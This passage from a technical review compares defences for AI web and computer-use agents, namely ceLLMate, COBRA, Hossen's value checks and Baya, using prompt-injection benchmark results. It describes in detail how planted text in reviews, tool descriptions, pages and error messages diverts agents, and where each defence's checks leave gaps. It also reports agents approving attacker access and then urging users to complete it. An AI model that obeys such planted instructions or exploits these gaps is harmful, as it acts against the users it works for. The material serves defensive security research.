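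The test was narrow. Every attack required a forbidden operation, and the researchers had written the map themselves. They also did not measure how many ordinary tasks an agent could complete with ceLLMate running. They left out WASP's Reddit goals, which mostly involve posting phishing links or harassment, because ceLLMate does not check the content of permitted comments.

Researchers disagree about how well ceLLMate protects against branch steering, in which misleading content on the screen sends an agent down the wrong branch of its plan. Meng and colleagues say ceLLMate blocks it because the extension never relies on the screen to interpret an action. Foerster and colleagues argue in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that a sandbox like ceLLMate does not prevent manipulation within the actions an agent is allowed to take.

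Foerster and colleagues seem to be right. ceLLMate can stop a misdirected click from sending a forbidden request. But if a bank employee asks an agent to approve some loans and reject others based on what the applications say, the agent needs permission to do both. ceLLMate leaves both permissions available throughout the task, so a misleading application could still get the agent to approve a loan it should have rejected.

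### COBRA's permissions follow the plan

Zingrillo and colleagues designed COBRA to make permissions depend on the branch of the plan that the agent is executing. COBRA keeps the planner and the quarantined vision model of CaMeL for computer use and adds the following steps:

1. The user approves descriptions of the sites and tools the agent may use. COBRA stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each description, and any change requires new approval.
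2. The planner writes the program using the user's request and these descriptions. If the task needs a security-critical value that neither the user nor an authorised source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it.
3. Ordinary code identifies the program's branches. The planner model then assigns each branch the sites, operations and tools it may use, and limits on the values it may send.
4. While the program runs, a component called the Branch Resolution Hub keeps track of the active branch and its limits.
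5. Two proxies check everything that leaves. One checks HTTP requests, and the other checks calls to tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets services offer named tools to agents.

With a sitemap, COBRA allows a request $q$ in branch $b$ only if

$$\mathrm{op}(q) \in A_b \quad \text{and} \quad c(q) \text{ is true for every } c \in C_b$$

where $\mathrm{op}(q)$ is the named operation, $A_b$ is the set of operations allowed in the branch, and $C_b$ is the set of limits on values, including any inherited from enclosing branches. ceLLMate, by contrast, uses one set of permissions for the whole task. In COBRA, permissions specific to a branch expire when the program leaves it.

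For example, a program might buy an item if its displayed price is at most $50. The vision model must output the price as a number or indicate that none is visible, and ordinary code then picks the branch. If only the buying branch allows orders, the HTTP proxy blocks an order from any other branch, wherever the vision model clicks. The proxy can also compare values, so if the limits allow a request with $40 in the price field, it blocks one with $80.

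The same rules apply to HTTP requests and MCP calls, so an attacker can't avoid a limit by getting the agent to use a tool instead of the website.

### Results on STEER-Bench

COBRA blocked every attack in STEER-Bench, the branch-steering benchmark from the previous section:

| System | Attack cases | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 74 | 94.4% |
| CaMeL for computer use | 74 | 89.5% |
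| COBRA with the relevant protection turned off | 199 | 87.6% |
| COBRA | 199 | 0% |

The first two systems ran only 74 of the 199 cases because they don't support MCP tools or approved descriptions, which some cases involve. The third row shows that most of the attacks would have worked if COBRA had lacked the protection each one targeted.

COBRA's result of zero successful attacks mainly shows that it enforces the limits it sets, because the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if its action breaks the limits in force at that moment. The result doesn't show whether those limits are the right ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes this point about agent policies in general, and describes checking that a policy matches the user's intentions as an open research problem. Zingrillo and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how COBRA works but cannot see the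 plan or adapt to it.

COBRA reportedly keeps 97% of utility on STEER-Bench, measured against CaMeL for computer use rather than an ordinary agent. It wrongly blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 harmless cases. All four were in the two groups that test whether permissions expire between branches and whether limits hold in nested ones. Together, those groups contain 15 attack cases and at most 15 harmless ones, so COBRA failed at least a quarter of their harmless cases. This suggests that the false alarm rate could be higher in tasks with complicated plans than the overall rate of about 3%.

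COBRA also blocked all 1,259 attacks within its scope on four published benchmarks. Of those attacks, 1,210 came from MCPTox, in which attackers plant instructions in the descriptions of MCP tools, so the result is stronger evidence about tools than about websites. The agent completed 79% of the user's tasks under these attacks, compared with 100% without enforcement. Zingrillo and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to poor plans rather than to the proxy blocking legitimate calls.

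### Restricting the site or the operation

WASP directly tests how much a sitemap adds. For 19 of its 21 attacker goals, the attack requires a request that the user's task does not.

Without a sitemap, COBRA can only limit which hosts the agent contacts, much as Chrome does with Agent Origin Sets. That limit blocked the five attacks that involved another site, but all 14 attacks within the same site succeeded. With ceLLMate's sitemaps of GitLab and Reddit, COBRA blocked all 19 attacks, and the agent still completed every harmless task.

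For example, when a user asks an agent to comment on a GitLab issue, the plan allows the agent to read issues and send a request to the address for "notes", GitLab's term for comments. One of WASP's attacks instead tries to add a deploy key, which can give an outsider access to a project's code.

| Request | Host-level restriction | Operation-level restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | Allowed | Allowed |
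| Post a comment | Allowed | Allowed |
| Add a deploy key | Allowed | Blocked |
| Send data to the attacker's site | Blocked | Blocked |

Comments and deploy keys have different addresses on the same host, so only an operation-level rule can tell them apart.

Site-level rules can also be too strict. Zverev and colleagues tested a guard that asked for approval whenever an agent sent data from one site to another. In one task, the agent had to compare a discount on a deals site with the product's usual price on a shopping search engine. It only needed to copy the product's name across, but the guard interrupted all 25 runs, while SPIDES interrupted four.

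### Checking the values as well

An agent can also perform the right operation with the wrong details. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested planted notes that led agents to approve an outside application's access to the user's account, or to register a webhook, an address that a service automatically sends data to. The webhook would have sent the account's billing events to the attacker.

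Before the agent starts, Hossen's defence records what the user's task authorises, such as a specific application and account or a specific webhook address. The service then rejects any request whose details don't match.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 73 of 73 | 0 of 70 |

The check allowed all 73 actions that users had explicitly authorised. It did not make the agents, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, any harder to mislead. They sent the attacker's request in all 70 runs and sometimes tried again, and the check rejected 103 requests in total. Seven of ten attacks still got through when Claude Haiku 4.5 was given an instruction that only the user's task could authorise access.

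In another test, the user authorised an application's access to one account, but the page requested access to a different one. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the page's request in all five runs, and the service rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight runs and didn't approve. A permission to "approve access", or even one that named the application but not the account, would have allowed Claude Haiku 4.5's mistaken approvals.

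Hossen's test sites were simple, and the code that extracted the permitted values only had to recognise a few known task wordings. If a user tells the agent to complete whatever setup a page lists, they have not authorised any particular address, so the service would reject even legitimate registrations until the user named one.

The attack could also continue after the service blocked it. In 49 of the 53 blocked attempts to gain account access, the agent's final report told the user to approve the access as a next step, and a user who did so would complete the attack.

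### COBRA's effect on ordinary tasks

Zingrillo and colleagues measured COBRA's utility on 361 tasks from OSWorld-MCP, which adds MCP tools to OSWorld. Each system had up to five attempts per task.

| Model operating the screen | COBRA's planner | Reactive agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GPT-5 | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenCUA-7B | GPT-5 | 23.8% | 32.4% |
| OpenCUA-32B | GPT-5 | 30.7% | 33.2% |
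| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 38.8% |

COBRA looks better than no defence in the first three rows only because a much stronger model did the planning. The last two rows are a fairer measure of how much the defence reduces task completion, since the same model filled both roles. With COBRA, Claude Sonnet 5 completed about a quarter fewer tasks, and Kimi K2.5 about 40% fewer.

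With GPT-5 and UI-TARS, COBRA completed 78 tasks (21.6%) on its first attempt. Merging five plans into one larger program allowed several attempts and raised the total to 105 (29.1%).

On 86 tasks that Foerster and colleagues had also used, COBRA completed 36, compared with 22 for their design. COBRA had MCP tools, which gave it other ways to complete tasks, and the tools' descriptions could help the planner even when the agent used the screen. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that permissions make agents more capable.

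With GPT-5 and UI-TARS, COBRA cost $0.33 per task, or $0.59 with merged plans, excluding the cost of running UI-TARS locally. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, it cost $0.63 per task, compared with $0.29 for the reactive agent, though COBRA's figure includes repeated attempts and the reactive agent's covers only one. Assigning permissions to branches added only about 9% to token use with GPT-5 and UI-TARS. Planning for screens the planner cannot see adds more to the cost.

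None of the websites in these tests had an approved sitemap, so COBRA restricted only which hosts the agent could contact. The results don't show how operation-level restrictions would affect a wide range of ordinary tasks. WASP does test those restrictions, but its harmless tasks are simple ones, such as posting a comment or upvoting a post.

### Building sitemaps by crawling

Websites rarely publish agent sitemaps, so Zingrillo and colleagues built a tool called MESA to draft them. MESA follows a site's links and records its pages, forms and fields. A language model then proposes a list of useful operations, such as searching or editing. The site's owner corrects the list, and MESA turns it into a sitemap and matching MCP tools. COBRA uses these only after the user has approved them too.

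Zingrillo and colleagues checked whether the unedited drafts contained the operations that agents needed for two sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Fully covered | Partly covered | Not sufficiently covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Reddit tasks from WebArena | 18 (69%) | 3 | 5 |
| 25 website tasks from OSWorld-MCP | 18 (72%) | 7 in total | |

This is a useful start, but the test measured coverage, not security. A draft could include every operation a task needs and still describe one of them incorrectly. It could also omit a field, in which case COBRA cannot limit that field's value.

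Reviewing a draft could be tedious because COBRA's users are supposed to review the entire map, including its descriptions, and GitLab documents roughly 190 operations in its public API. A third party could do most of this work, but someone would have to repeat it when the site changed.

Site owners know their own operations best, but Zingrillo and colleagues doubt that all of them will want to provide sitemaps. Some earn advertising revenue from human visitors, and others may not want agents to use their operations. Without a sitemap, COBRA falls back on host-level limits, which failed to stop 14 of the 19 WASP attacks.

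### What the checks cannot cover

Some important values never appear in a request. If a checkout request lists only the items, COBRA has to get the price from the screen, where the vision model may confuse it with a price in an advertisement or review. ceLLMate avoids some of this confusion by reading the total from a specific page element, but the sitemap must identify that element correctly.

Harmful free text is also hard to block, because a harmless comment and an abusive one go to the same address in the same field. For this reason, COBRA could not block WASP's remaining two attacks. Valid tool calls can also hide harmful effects. In 13 MCPTox cases, the malicious call was identical to the legitimate one, but the attacker's server handled it differently.

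Unexpected situations cause different problems for the two systems. Under ceLLMate, the agent can improvise, but it keeps permissions that the user granted for other parts of the task. Zingrillo and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by planting a review. COBRA prevents the agent from leaving its plan, so an unexpected screen is more likely to make the task fail. The researchers suggest training planners on computer tasks to anticipate more of these situations.

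Both systems also miss actions that don't pass through the channels they check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists complete mediation, which means checking every request, among the basic principles of security. ceLLMate does not check WebSockets, connections that many sites use for live updates, because their message formats often differ from site to site.

COBRA's proxies cover only HTTP and MCP, while an email program may send messages over SMTP and a desktop application may write directly to the disk. In OS-Harm, 30 of the 51 injections used channels that the HTTP proxy does not inspect. COBRA still stopped them because the planner never read the planted instructions, but COBRA's limits on values would not apply to an email or file operation already in the plan. Zingrillo and colleagues say that extending those limits will be difficult because desktop applications have no common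 interface that shows what each action means.

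## Baya: replacing clicks with named website operations

COBRA checks the request that a click sends, but it still relies on a vision model to find the right button. An agent wouldn't need to find buttons if it could call a website's operations by name, such as "search products" or "post comment". *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) argues that web agents should work this way by default and write the whole program before reading anything on the live site. Chow and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that paper, built such an agent, called Baya.

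### Named operations and a fixed program

CaMeL for computer use could fix its plan in advance and still do the wrong thing, because the effect of a click depends on the page. Baya replaces clicks with named operations, such as posting a comment, that do the same thing whatever the page shows.

Naming the operations doesn't stop hijacking by itself. Piet and colleagues describe a reactive agent summarising a product's reviews. It calls one operation to fetch the reviews, reads a planted instruction in one of them, and then calls another operation to add an item to the cart. Both calls are valid and work as documented. With compile-and-execute, the program for summarising reviews contains no call that changes the cart, and nothing in the reviews can add such a call.

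In the GitLab example, the program could be a single call that posts a given comment on a given issue without ever fetching the issue's description. If the right comment depended on whether the issue mentions data loss, the program could fetch the description and ask a quarantined reader for a yes or no. Text planted in the description could then make the program post the wrong one of two comments, but it could not make the user's profile public.

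*Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar design to make agents more reliable. One test task was to rank hotels in Anchorage by their total distance to several museums. An agent that worked by clicking never computed the distance from each hotel to each museum. Given an operation that returns the distance between two places, an agent could do the task with a short loop.

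Their design is less strict about security. If an operation fails, the agent can choose another one or go back to clicking. A model that has read the page would then be choosing actions again, which compile-and-execute is meant to prevent.

### How many web tasks fit a fixed program

Piet and colleagues went through the tasks in WebArena and asked whether someone could write a program for each one in advance, using only the user's request and a description of the site's operations. They sorted the tasks into three groups:

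- **Fixed code is enough.** An example is adding the highest-rated headphones under a certain price to the cart.
- **The program also needs a model to interpret text.** The steps are fixed, but a quarantined reader has to judge something, such as whether a review is negative.
- **The steps come from the content.** An example is "read my emails and complete all the action items inside them".

| Site | Tasks | Fixed code | Also needs a model | Steps come from content |
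|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 192 | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| Shop administration | 184 | 82% | 18% | 0 |
| Forum | 129 | 82% | 18% | 0 |
| GitLab | 204 | 91% | 9% | 0 |
| Map | 128 | 79% | 21% | 0 |
| Wikipedia | 23 | 9% | 91% | 0 |
| All | 860 | 81% | 19% | 0 |

The total is 48 higher than the 812 tasks that *Web$hell* (2026) reports for WebArena-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark. Piet and colleagues may have counted tasks that span two sites once for each site, which could explain the difference.

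No agent attempted any of these tasks. One annotator labelled each site's tasks, and all six annotators then reviewed the labels together. They assumed that every site had a complete and trustworthy set of named operations, which real sites don't have. The figures are therefore an upper bound on what compile-and-execute could do today.

The zero in the last column is partly due to WebArena's tasks, which mostly spell out what the user wants. Ma and colleagues found that some AgentDojo tasks do tell the agent to follow whatever instructions a file or message contains. Real users probably make such requests too, but WebArena can't show how often.

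### A contract for each operation

A planner that can't look at the site has to know exactly what each operation does. Baya therefore gives every operation $f$ a contract with four parts:

$$C(f) = (\Sigma, P, Q, E)$$

$\Sigma$ gives the types of the inputs and outputs, $P$ the conditions that must hold before the call, $Q$ what the call returns and changes, and $E$ the errors it can produce. Chow and colleagues illustrate this with a product search:

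| Part | Contract for `search_products` |
|---|---|
| Types | Takes a text query. Returns a list of products, each with a stock code, name, price, availability, web address and, if there is one, a rating |
| Preconditions | The query isn't empty, and the login is valid if the catalogue is protected |
| Effects | Returns matching products in order of relevance. Changes nothing on the site |
| Errors | Reports a login error if the site refuses access. Returns an empty list if nothing matches |

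The code behind the contract can send a request to the shop's API, the interface that the shop's server offers to other programs, and convert the reply into the list. Alternatively, it can open the shop's search page in an invisible browser and read each product's name and price from fixed places on the page. The planner doesn't need to know which method the operation uses. In both cases, ordinary code written beforehand decides what to request or click, so there is no vision model that a fake button could mislead.

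Suppose the user wants the highest-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200. The program could call `search_products`, discard anything over budget or out of stock, sort the rest by rating, and pass the first stock code to the add-to-cart operation. If a seller's listing contained an instruction for agents to ignore the budget, that text would arrive in the "name" field, and the price comparison would still remove a $2,000 pair.

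The types themselves provide little of this protection, because a name can contain any sentence. Masking is stricter and lets only numbers, dates and fixed options through to the agent. Baya can accept free text because a program handles it and the planner never reads it.

Preconditions can prevent less obvious failures. The test shop's documentation describes product options as optional, but adding clothing or shoes to the cart fails unless the request includes a size and colour. The valid sizes and colours also vary by product, so the program has to look them up first. The planner would have no way of knowing this without a note in the contract.

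### From request to result

Once the contracts exist, Baya handles a task in five steps:

1. The planner receives the user's request, the name of the account, notes about the site and a catalogue of operations. GitLab's API alone has 1,028 operations, too many to read in full, so the planner searches the catalogue and opens only the contracts it needs.
2. It writes a Python program. A sandbox blocks the planner's access to the network, the website and the user's login details.
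3. It writes tests that replace the website with invented responses, and runs the program against them. The tests include failed requests, empty results and missing fields.
4. A separate process, which does have the login details, runs the program on the live site.
5. If the program fails, the planner gets its old program and a restricted error message, and revises the program. It can do this up to three times.

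The tests use invented data, so they can't show how the live site behaves. In one example, a shop's documentation lists the quantity as optional when adding an item to a wishlist, but the live site returns an error without it. The tests would miss this, but they would confirm that the program detects and reports failed requests, so that the planner can add the quantity on the next attempt.

Baya's main difference from designs that write only one plan is that it can repair a program that fails. Repairs are risky on real accounts, because a program that fails halfway may already have posted a comment or placed an order. The revised program could then repeat that action unless the planner checks whether it was already done.

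A program may also call a quarantined reader while it runs, for example to classify reviews. Chow and colleagues found that only 13 of 627 generated programs contained such a call, and 11 (1.8%) executed it. Piet and colleagues had estimated that 16% of tasks on the same four sites would need a model.

Part of the difference is that 105 programs used approximate text matching, which compares strings by similarity, instead of a model. This gives attackers fewer chances to influence a model through planted instructions, but it can miss matches a model would catch. For example, when the task is to find reviewers who say a product's ear cups are too small, a search for "small" will miss a reviewer who describes the same problem in other words.

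### Utility on 581 tasks

Chow and colleagues tested Baya on four WebArena sites: GitLab, the shop, its administration pages and the forum. They used the revised task descriptions from WebArena-Verified. They excluded tasks that span several sites and 42 that were ambiguous or impossible, which left 581. They also changed how some tasks are graded, because WebArena sometimes checks for a particular page visit or browser request, and Baya may produce neither.

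The evaluation compared Baya with two reactive agents. One had only a browser. The other also had the same API descriptions and notes for each site as Baya.

| Model | Reactive, browser only | Reactive, browser and APIs | Baya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 59.0% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.9% | 70.7% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.0% | 70.4% | 72.8% |
| Average | 55.1% | 66.7% | 77.8% |

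The middle column helps separate two possible reasons for Baya's higher utility. Adding the APIs, the change from the first column to the second, raises utility by 11.6 percentage points. Replacing step-by-step choices with a program written in advance, the change from the second column to the third, raises it by another 11.1 points. Without the middle agent, readers could wrongly credit the whole 22.7-point gain to compile-and-execute.

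Even so, the second gain is hard to attribute to planning ahead itself, because Baya's planner ran inside commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and could test and repair its work, while the reactive agents called the models directly and had to stop after 30 steps. Baya also used about twice as many tokens as the reactive agent with APIs.

An earlier version of Baya also fixed its plan in advance, but wrote the plan as a structured list of calls for a simple engine to carry out. Based on the paper's site-level results, that version completed 59% of the tasks on average, fewer than the reactive agent with the same APIs. Committing to a plan early seems to have reduced task completion, and writing real code more than made up for it. Chow and colleagues think code helps because many tasks involve filtering, ranking and going through long lists of records.

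The average also depends heavily on the forum, where Baya beat both reactive agents by at least 39.6 points with every model. On the other three sites combined, Baya completed 81% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 64% for the reactive agent with APIs. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, both completed 77%, and with GPT-5.6 Luna, Baya completed 71% and the reactive agent 76%. Baya is clearly competitive with undefended agents, which is impressive for a system with this kind of security, but the evidence that it is generally better is weaker than the averages make it look.

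Some tasks are easier in a browser than through an API. To reorder an item, a person opens the order history and clicks "Reorder". A program using the shop's API has to find the customer's number, work out which past order the user means, create a cart, add the item, supply the shipping and billing details and submit the order, and each of these steps can fail.

On other tasks, writing a program made mistakes less likely. One request was for a customer's completed orders and spending over the previous four months. The reactive agent filtered by date and status but not by customer, so it reported someone else's figures. Baya's program included all three filters.

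### What the WASP result measures

Chow and colleagues tested security using WASP's 21 attacker goals, each with two user tasks and two ways of presenting the attack. This gives 84 cases, 48 on GitLab and 36 on the forum. They ran the cases on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The reported attack success rates are 0% for Baya, 16.2% for the reactive agent with APIs and 25.5% for the browser-only agent. An attack counts as successful if the injection influenced what the agent did, whether or not the attacker reached the goal. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the original tests, agents began to follow the attacker's instructions in 16–86% of cases but completed the attacker's task in only 0–17%.

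The gap is even wider here. The table averages the six combinations of model and site:

| | Reactive, browser only | Reactive, browser and APIs | Baya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent diverted | 25.5% | 16.2% | 0% |
| Attacker's goal achieved | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| User's task completed | 79.7% | 74.5% | 75.0% |

The 0.9% comes entirely from DeepSeek V4 Flash on the forum, where two of 36 attacks succeeded. No attack against the browser-only agent was completed, so Baya could not improve on that measure. Diversion still matters because an agent that starts following an attacker's instructions might well finish carrying them out under a stronger attack than WASP's fixed ones.

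The diversion rates also show that APIs alone are an unreliable defence. APIs cut diversion from 46.0% to 2.1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash on GitLab, perhaps because an API returns only the requested data rather than a whole page. But diversion rose from 27.8% to 52.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash on the forum.

Baya's attack success rate of zero follows from its design, since the planner never reads the planted text. An adaptive attacker would have more to gain from targeting the quarantined reader, the error messages, or the process that builds the interface, none of which WASP tests properly.

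Baya also failed some of the ordinary tasks in this test. On the forum with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 61.1% of them, while the reactive agent with APIs completed 91.7%. No attack diverted either agent, so for that model and site Baya reduced utility with no measured gain in security.

### Time, money and the comparison with masking

Baya took an average of 327 seconds and cost $0.70 per task, compared with 87 seconds and $0.34 for the reactive agent with APIs, and 60 seconds and $0.16 for the browser-only agent. Most of the extra time goes into writing and testing the program. The earlier version, which wrote lists of calls, took 82 seconds but cost slightly more.

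Five minutes is a long time to wait for a comment on an issue. For tasks that people repeat, a service could save the program and run it again. Chow and colleagues expect this to narrow the gap or even reverse it, but they have not measured the savings.

They also compared Baya with masking, which hides strangers' text from a reactive agent. Masking needs rules for each site, and its published code had them only for GitLab, so the comparison covers that one site and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6:

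| | Masking | Baya |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab tasks completed, out of 154 | 116 (75.3%) | 143 (92.9%) |
| WASP attacks that diverted the agent, out of 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Users' tasks completed in those 48 cases | 100% | 100% |

Masking's 75.3% should be compared with Baya's 92.9%, not with Baya's overall 77.8%, which covers four sites and three models. The 154 tasks also differ from the 41 task templates that Nikolić and colleagues used in their own test of masking.

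Baya was also cheaper and faster than masking, which averaged $4.01 and 469 seconds. The averages for Baya and masking may cover different tasks, because masking ran only on GitLab, but the cost difference is too large for that to matter much.

Baya's lead on GitLab comes at least partly from the work put into its interface. With no defence, the reactive agent with APIs completed 77.3% of the same 154 tasks, about the same as masking. Nikolić and colleagues object that typed interfaces need a lot of work on every site, while masking needs only a short list of rules. A fair comparison would have to include that work, which nobody has measured.

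### Building the interface for each site

Chow and colleagues built their interfaces by hand. They started from each site's API, corrected its documentation and filled the gaps with code that operates the web page.

The sites' APIs had large gaps. WebArena's forum offers only 16 API operations, enough for 33% of its 129 tasks, even though Piet and colleagues judged that a fixed program could complete each one. It has no operation for voting, for instance. GitLab has far more operations but none for generating the token that a news-feed reader needs. The shop's API finds products only by exact title, so a program couldn't use it to find "the makeup removal kit I bought in summer 2022".

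Jiang and colleagues explain why such gaps are common. Companies often publish APIs for looking up information but leave the steps that complete a task, such as choosing a seat or getting a refund, to their web pages. Some steps also depend on the user's current session. For example, cancelling a subscription may require signing in, clicking through several offers to stay and confirming.

Code that operates a page can fill these gaps, but it may break when the page changes. Choosing how much each operation should do is also difficult. If an operation performs only a single click, the planner has to work out the whole sequence without seeing the page. A single "checkout" operation is easy to call, but it has to let the program specify the shipping and payment, or it will make those choices silently.

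A language model could do much of this work by exploring the site, but that would give attackers a new opening. Piet and colleagues point out that the model would read reviews and comments along the way. A planted instruction could make it write an operation that is described as fetching reviews but also sends data elsewhere. Every later program that used the operation would run the attack, even if Baya kept the planner away from the live site.

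The Baya paper suggests building operations from a site's source code, or from traffic recorded on test accounts that contain no text from strangers. Automatic checks could then confirm that each operation sends only the requests it declares, and a person could review it before use. Building operations for many sites and keeping them up to date is an open problem.

Websites could also provide the operations themselves. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation site, describes a trial of WebMCP, a proposed standard for doing so. A page registers tools such as "checkout" and defines their inputs and outputs, so an agent no longer has to guess what a button does. These definitions would supply part of each Baya contract.

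However, WebMCP doesn't fit compile-and-execute neatly, because an agent has to visit a site to learn which tools it offers, and Baya's planner needs the full list before any visit. A separate program could collect the lists in advance, but it would have to keep strangers' text out of the tools' descriptions. Complex sites may also need substantial code changes to support WebMCP, and the standard may still change.

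### Error messages as a way in

Repairs require sending some information from the live site to the planner, which otherwise receives none. An error such as "invalid filter field: category" is useful and harmless. But many websites repeat part of the request in their error messages. If a program looked up a project by a name that a stranger had chosen, and the site's "not found" error included that name, the stranger's text would reach the planner.

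Baya requires error messages to contain only diagnostics that the trusted interface itself produces, and nothing from users' content. Chow and colleagues treat an operation that breaks this rule as outside their threat model. The rule is demanding for whoever writes the interface, since one careless message among a thousand operations would let users' content reach the planner, which Baya is meant to prevent. Passing on only a fixed error code, which Piet and colleagues propose as one option, would be safer but less helpful to the planner.

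Some failures produce no error. If the user misspells "furniture" as "furnture", the program may search for the misspelled word, find nothing and report that nothing exists. A reactive agent would see the empty page and probably try again. Baya accepts an empty result as valid, so it doesn't start a repair. Piet and colleagues suggest asking the user about unclear requests before writing the program, or running several versions of a search when the search changes nothing on the site.

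### Tasks and attacks outside the guarantee

Baya can't safely carry out a request to open an email from the user's boss and do whatever the email says, because the program must be written before anyone knows what the email asks for. Baya would need to return to the user, who could read the email and make a new request. Piet and colleagues also prefer reactive agents for open-ended exploration, sites that change often, and tasks across many sites, some of which will have no interface.

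If a system switches from Baya to a reactive agent when a program fails, an attacker who can make the program fail can then target the vulnerable reactive agent. Piet and colleagues would allow the switch only if the user confirms it and the reactive agent has fewer permissions, such as read-only access.

Chow and colleagues also exclude outcome manipulation from their goals. Piet and colleagues give the example of an agent that approves a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, if a model judges the change to be valid. Text in the change could mislead the model, and the program would then approve bad code while running exactly as written. One of WebArena's tasks, deleting negative reviews, carries a similar risk because the program deletes whichever reviews a model judges to be negative.

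In practice, Baya may resist outcome manipulation better than this exclusion suggests. In 98% of the programs' runs, no model read the site's content, so planted instructions had no model to mislead. In the "dotfiles" example, where a masked agent could invite a colleague to an attacker's repository, a Baya program could use ordinary code to reject any repository whose name didn't match exactly. Approximate matching offers less protection, because an attacker might only need a repository with a similar name.
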